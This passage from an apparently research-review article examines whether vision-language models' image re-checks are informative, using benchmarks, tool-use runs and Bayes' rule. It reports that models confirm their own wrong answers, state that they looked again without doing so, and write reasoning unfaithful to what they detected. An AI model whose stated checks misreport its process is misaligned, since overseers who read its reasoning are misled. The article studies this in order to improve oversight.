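Unlike training, a crop may restore detail that the original image tokens lack. For example, when software shrinks a picture from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,456 by 819, a region a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the picture covers about 95 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. If a tool crops that region from the original picture and enlarges it to 1,456 by 819, it covers about 1,520 patches. The crop recovers some of the detail lost in shrinking. Enlarging it adds no further detail, but spreading the same pixels over more patches may make them easier to read.

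*VisReflect* (2026) lists several models that learn to go back to the image. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 learn through reinforcement learning to zoom, crop or search, while Thyme and PixelReasoner write code or otherwise manipulate the picture. *VisReflect* warns that repeatedly encoding new images slows a model down. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on MM-Vet, DeepEyes took 5 seconds per question and PixelReasoner took 64, compared with 3 for the model both were built on.

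The gains over that model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, have been mixed. In the same tests, it scored 56.6 on MM-Vet, while DeepEyes scored 60.3 and PixelReasoner scored 53.0. On V*Bench, where small details matter most, Lv and colleagues report 82.2 percent for Thyme and 83.8 percent for their own model, which never zooms. The two models were trained differently, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that many of the details in that test were present in the original tokens and the model wasn't using them.

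### A harder test with stronger tools

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of answers with and without image tools. Its benchmark has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a video, about what people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or which team probably won a rugby match. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers rejected the other 2,944, mostly because the answer was plainly visible or people might disagree about it.

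People answered 93.1 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, reached 53.6 percent at its highest effort setting, and 6.6 percent without the image or video.

Claude Opus 5 assigned a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It classified 53 percent as perceptual errors, such as mistaking one person for another or misjudging which way something faced. Another 41 percent involved things the scene implied but did not show, and 5 percent were reasoning errors.

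These shares depend on some debatable choices. The largest cause, at 21 percent, was missing the decisive cue. This was classed as an error about implied things, even though the cue was often in plain view. Counting it as perceptual would bring the perceptual share to about 75 percent. The labelling model also received only the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, without the picture or the chain of thought. If the tested model judged two distances correctly and then compared them wrongly, its short final answer would look like a misjudged distance. The 5 percent for reasoning is therefore probably too low.

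Guo and colleagues then gave 388 of the tasks to models in Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model run code, crop and enlarge pictures, and extract video frames.

| Program and model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy with tools | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Thinking tokens per task, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
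| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 112 | 30 | 43,764 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 96 | 30 | 42,237 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% | 63 | 33 | 6,541 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% | 53 | 28 | 2,040 |

Every combination improved. Overall, the tools turned about a third of the wrong answers right and about a fifth of the right answers wrong. But each agent started the task afresh instead of revising an earlier answer, so a second attempt without tools would also have changed some answers in both directions.

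The main confound is computation. Claude Code gained 16 to 21 points but used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens as a single answer. Codex gained 5 to 8 points with at most about twice as many tokens as a single answer. The two programs also ran different models, and no run tested the same thinking budget without the tools. Extra thinking can't easily explain all of the gains, since GPT-6 Astra was already at its highest effort setting when it gave its single answers, and Codex still improved on them. But it's unknown how much of Claude Code's larger gain came from looking at the image again rather than thinking for longer.

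The causes of the remaining failures are more informative than the totals. Across all four combinations, failures fell from 944 to 759.

| Cause of failure | Single answer | With tools | Original failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | 35% |
| Missed the decisive cue | 154 | 110 | 34% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | 39% |
| Misread which way something faced | 117 | 93 | 40% |
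| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 | 24% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 | 33% |
| Errors of reasoning (three kinds) | 47 | 56 | 9–31% |

With the tools, the models made fewer of the errors that a closer look should fix, but slightly more reasoning errors. If the tools had only given the models more room to think, we would expect reasoning errors to fall at least as much as the others. The numbers are small, though, and a model that sees a scene correctly may go on to make a reasoning mistake it never reached before.

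The number of depth errors barely changed. The agents repaired about a quarter of the original ones but made almost as many new ones. An enlarged crop of a flat picture is still flat, so it can't show whether a lamp hangs above a man or behind him. Unlike the blurred footnote error, these errors persist because the pixels don't record depth directly. People infer it from shadows, lighting and familiar sizes.

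The benchmark may understate how much tools can help with misread charts. Reviewers removed any task that a sharp crop would have solved, and correcting a misread bar is that kind of task.

Guo and colleagues describe four runs in detail, including two in which new visual evidence clearly led to a better reading. In the rugby task, Claude Opus 5 at first said the home side had won, mistaking a kneeling opponent for a beaten player. Over 121 steps with tools, it extracted frames at increasing rates, enlarged a small group of players just after the final whistle, and correctly concluded that the team in white had won. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools on a twenty-minute film, invented a story about opera glasses. With tools, it tiled frames into one large picture, zoomed in on a few seconds, and found a dropped handkerchief instead.

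The other two runs went wrong. One task shows a light bulb hanging near a bald man and asks where it would land relative to his body if it fell. In all three single answers, Claude Opus 5 correctly put the landing spot behind him. With tools, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, measured their positions in pixels, and drew a vertical line down from the bulb. The line passed through his head, so the model answered that the bulb would hit him. It had raised the possibility that the bulb hung further back, but dismissed it after misreading the light on his forehead.

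In the last run, GPT-6 Astra watched a woman in a workshop take pieces from other workers, inspect them and hand them back. Its single answer without tools mentioned that she handed them back. With tools, it sampled the right seconds of video at a high rate and revised its description of her job, but left out that she returned the pieces. Guo and colleagues found more generally that agents sometimes reasoned their way out of a correct first reading. Claude Code's failed runs with Claude Opus 5 took a median of 81 steps, compared with 67 for its successful runs. Harder tasks probably take longer anyway, but a long inspection of the image is not evidence that the answer is right.

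## How far a stated re-check can be trusted

A model's chain of thought may include the sentence "I checked the figure again and it is 51." How strongly this supports a reading of 51 depends on how often the model would write the same sentence if the bar in the chart were really at 57.

### The odds rule

The odds that a reading is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A reading that is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. When a re-check confirms the reading, Bayes' rule gives

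new odds = old odds × P(confirmed | reading right) / P(confirmed | reading wrong).

If the model only rereads its own text, it will find 51 regardless of the bar's height. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. The reader learns nothing about the bar from this check, though it may be good evidence that the sum is right.

A re-check is informative only if the model rejects wrong readings more often than right ones, which it does not do if it doubts every reading equally or confirms them all.

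Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100 chart readings and gets 20 wrong, with 10 persistent misreadings and 10 occasional ones. A fresh reading confirms all 80 right values and exposes 7 of the occasional errors, but it also confirms the other 13 wrong values. Of the 93 confirmed readings, 86 percent are right, compared with 80 percent of the original 100. The rule gives the same result, since the initial odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × 1 / (13/20), or about 6.2 to 1, which matches 80 right readings to 13 wrong ones.

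| Check | Right readings confirmed | Wrong readings confirmed | Share of confirmed readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the text | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| One fresh reading | 80 | 13 | 86% |
| Fresh readings until every occasional error has shown up | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| One fresh reading, plus a crop that exposes half of the persistent errors | 80 | 8 | 91% |

Even with more fresh readings, at most 89 percent of the confirmed readings would be correct, because the persistent misreadings pass every time. The example also assumes, optimistically, that every correct reading passes. If the fresh reading wrongly contradicted 8 of them, 85 percent of the confirmed readings would be correct, and only 7 of the 15 contradicted readings would be wrong.

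### How often models confirm their answers

Even in text-only work, a re-check usually confirms the model's first answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined everything eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to mathematics problems. More than 90 percent of these reflections kept the answer the model already had, right or wrong, and for most models under 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Qwen3-8B gained the most, from 81.2 percent correct on its first answers to 84.7 percent on its final ones, so on balance reflection repaired less than a fifth of its wrong first answers. Models also tended to reflect more on easier problems, so a long series of re-checks doesn't mean that the problem is difficult.

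*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five wrong answers, all of them by fixing the format.

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring whether a stated re-check in a vision-language model's response is a sign that the answer is right. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark responses in which a model backtracked or verified a step, then calculated how often those responses were right. For VL-Rethinker, 65.5 percent were right, compared with 61.9 percent accuracy on geometry questions with the same way of choosing answers. The two figures were 49.5 and 49.7 percent for VLAA-Thinker-7B, and 28.1 and 31.0 percent for R1-VL-2B. The researchers reported the best result across several ways of choosing answers, so even these small differences may overstate how reliable the re-checks are.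 The marked responses also include checks of logic, so re-checks of the image could be more or less reliable than these figures suggest.

The same study compared taking the most common of four answers to a question with having the model judge which was best. Voting did better for four of the six models, in one case by almost 19 points. On the geometry questions, only two models judged better without the image, although Wu, Li and colleagues say that the judge did better without it. Seeing the image helped the other four by less than one point, so they were probably not using it much when judging.

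### Confirmation rates on medical images

Applying the odds rule requires knowing how often a check confirms a wrong reading. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for answers to questions about medical images, using six open models and five sets of questions. Each model answered a question, then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, without its earlier reasoning, and judged whether the answer was correct.

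On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. Even if they had accepted every right answer, their acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1 / 0.71, or about 1.4. That would raise a reading's chance of being right from 80 percent to 85 percent. Medical images are an unusually hard case, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general pictures.

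The models also accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, the odds that a model would accept its own wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for another model's. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own. Confirmation from a different model is therefore stronger evidence than a model's confirmation of its own answer, though two models can still share a misreading.

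Even when the models had to answer again without seeing their old answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0 percent of the cases where they had been wrong. In the illustrative example, the fresh reading exposed 35 percent of the errors. If it exposed only 21 percent, as in this result, the share of confirmed readings that were right would fall from 86 percent to about 84. *Recompute or Reuse?* reports a better result on ordinary questions, where a fresh attempt corrected roughly half of the errors.

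Jin, Zhao and colleagues had more success with a narrow measurement. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they used the two answers only to find a question about the image that would decide between them. If the model read a bar first as 51 and then as 57, the question might be whether the bar rises above 54. The model then answered that question from the image in a fresh context, without seeing either value, and a fixed rule determined the verdict from its answer.

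This check withdrew 23.9 percent of the wrong acceptances and 12.1 percent of the right ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.16 (0.879 / 0.761). The published counts imply that about 43 percent of the accepted answers were right before the check, and about 46 percent of those that passed it. Failing the check is more informative. It withdrew 2,809 wrong acceptances and 1,064 right ones, so 73 percent of the answers it rejected were wrong.

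The full method, MirageCheck, builds on this probe and cut false acceptance by an average of 14.6 percentage points more than the best method that hides the old answer. However, *When to Rethink* (2026) found that no single wording of a check was consistently best across tasks and that combining several improved the decisions.

A false confirmation can also do damage in later rounds. Jin, Zhao and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds. Depending on the question set, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, while the models corrected 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

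### Checking the reasoning sentence by sentence

All of these checks judge a final answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check the chain of thought itself. They divide it into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Only perception steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image. Their measure is

unfaithful perception rate = perception steps that misdescribe the image / all perception steps.

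Claude 4 Sonnet first describes the image, then labels each sentence. To validate these labels, two members of the research team counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in 300 chains from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The chains averaged 5.7 steps. One annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per chain and the other 3.4, and both counted an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps.

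Claude's counts matched theirs at 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. The comparison used totals for each chain, so a judge could agree that there was one error but blame a different sentence.

To repair a reasoning chain, a detector (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) finds the first unfaithful perception step that matters to the question. The original model is told that this step misdescribes the image. It keeps the earlier steps, rewrites this one in up to three attempts, and continues from the corrected text. The process repeats until the chain is complete.

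| Model | Questions | Unfaithful perception rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
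| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

The models evidently can correct many perceptual errors once told which sentence is wrong, but they have more trouble finding that sentence themselves. When ThinkLite-VL acted as its own detector on MMVP, the unfaithful perception rate fell only from 8.4 to 6.5 percent, and accuracy fell from 35.0 to 33.3 percent. So most of the improvement depended on the outside detector.

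The detector flagged 5,532 steps. The model repaired 38 percent of them on the first attempt, 23 percent of the remainder on the second, and 16 percent of the rest on the third. This left 2,217 steps, or 40 percent, unrepaired. If every step had had a 38 percent chance of repair on each attempt, about 24 percent would have remained. A mixture of occasional and persistent misreadings would be expected to produce this pattern. Uppaal and colleagues likewise think that in the unrepaired cases the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe the image correctly.

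The drop in the unfaithful perception rate probably overstates the improvement. One Claude model decided when a sentence was good enough, and another Claude model scored the result. The two agree closely on which sentences are unfaithful, with an F1 score of 97.8 in one test, so errors that both overlook would remain in the text and go uncounted. A rewritten sentence might also pass because it is vaguer. The gains in accuracy are smaller, but they are better evidence because they don't depend on either judge.

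### Whether the description is enough to answer from

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether someone could answer the question from a description of the image without seeing it. It trains a model to write a description of the image, then its reasoning, then its answer. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and the description. If it still reaches the correct answer, the description earns a reward separate from the one for the original answer.

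Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.2 percent accuracy over seven benchmarks with this training, and 50.3 percent with the same format but without the description reward. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 48.8 and 47.6 percent, respectively.

Li and colleagues also counted right answers whose descriptions did not suffice, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to attempt each question from the description alone. For the trained 7B model, the rates on the seven benchmarks average 8.7 percent of all questions. About one in six of its right answers therefore came with a description that didn't support it. The reward barely affected this. The average was also 8.7 percent without it, and for the smaller model it was 8.4 percent with the reward and 9.1 without. (The published averages are about a point higher and slightly more favourable to the method, perhaps because they are weighted.)

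Li and colleagues call these cases language shortcuts, meaning that the model answered from general knowledge instead of the picture. In some of them, though, the model may have used the picture. It still had the image tokens while it reasoned and answered, so it could have read a detail late without writing it down.

Outside training, a user has no answer key, so the check can't catch a false value. If the description misreads the bars as 42 and 51, the second pass gets 93 again and agrees with the first. The check can still catch a description that leaves something out, such as one that says only that the right-hand bar is taller. Agreement does show that the description contains the values behind the answer, so a person can compare them with the chart.

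### Which re-checks carry information

A model's description of a check is a poor guide to how it made the check, which matters more to someone overseeing the model by reading its reasoning. Models that wrote "let me check the image again" often failed to notice that the picture had been swapped.

| Re-check | What a confirmation says about the reading | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked again", in the same chain of thought | Little, unless something shows that the image was used | Any misreading already in the text |
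| Redoing the sum, or answering from the description | Nothing | Any false value that fits the rest of the text |
| Fresh reading without the old text | Something | Persistent misreadings |
| Enlarged crop of the original picture | More, if the first reading lacked detail | Wrong expectations, and errors in choosing the region |
| Narrow measurement made without seeing the old value | Something, and a failure says more | Errors in the measurement or in what it is taken to show |
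| Fresh reading by a different model | More than one by the same model | Misreadings that both models share |

A reader can often verify the last four from a log, which shows whether the software started a new context, which region a tool cropped and what question the model received. The log has no similar record to confirm a model's statement that it looked again.

A re-check that disagrees with the first reading deserves more attention than one that agrees. If a model first reads a bar as 51 and a fresh reading gives 57, at least one of the two is wrong, and the reader knows which bar to inspect. That is useful even when the second reading is no better than the first.

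### A written misreading is at least visible

A chain of thought can be worth reading even when the model's own re-check isn't useful. Someone who has the chart can compare "the right-hand bar is 51" with the picture in a few seconds, whereas an answer of 93 with no working doesn't show which part of the chart to check. The chains that Uppaal and colleagues examined had only about three perception steps each to compare.

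A person can verify a model's re-check only if they have the image and can read it more reliably than the model. Most people could check a bar in a chart or the number of legs on a dog, but few would count 106 rings to verify a total, and a medical image may need a specialist.

What a model writes about an image may also differ from what it detected or used. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested models on pairs of images with several differences. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 percent for detecting differences but 58.3 percent for how faithfully its reasoning reflected them. In some failures, a model attended to the right region and then wrote an explanation that conflicted with it. False sentences in the explanation are worth correcting, but the model may not have based its answer on what it wrote, whether true or false.
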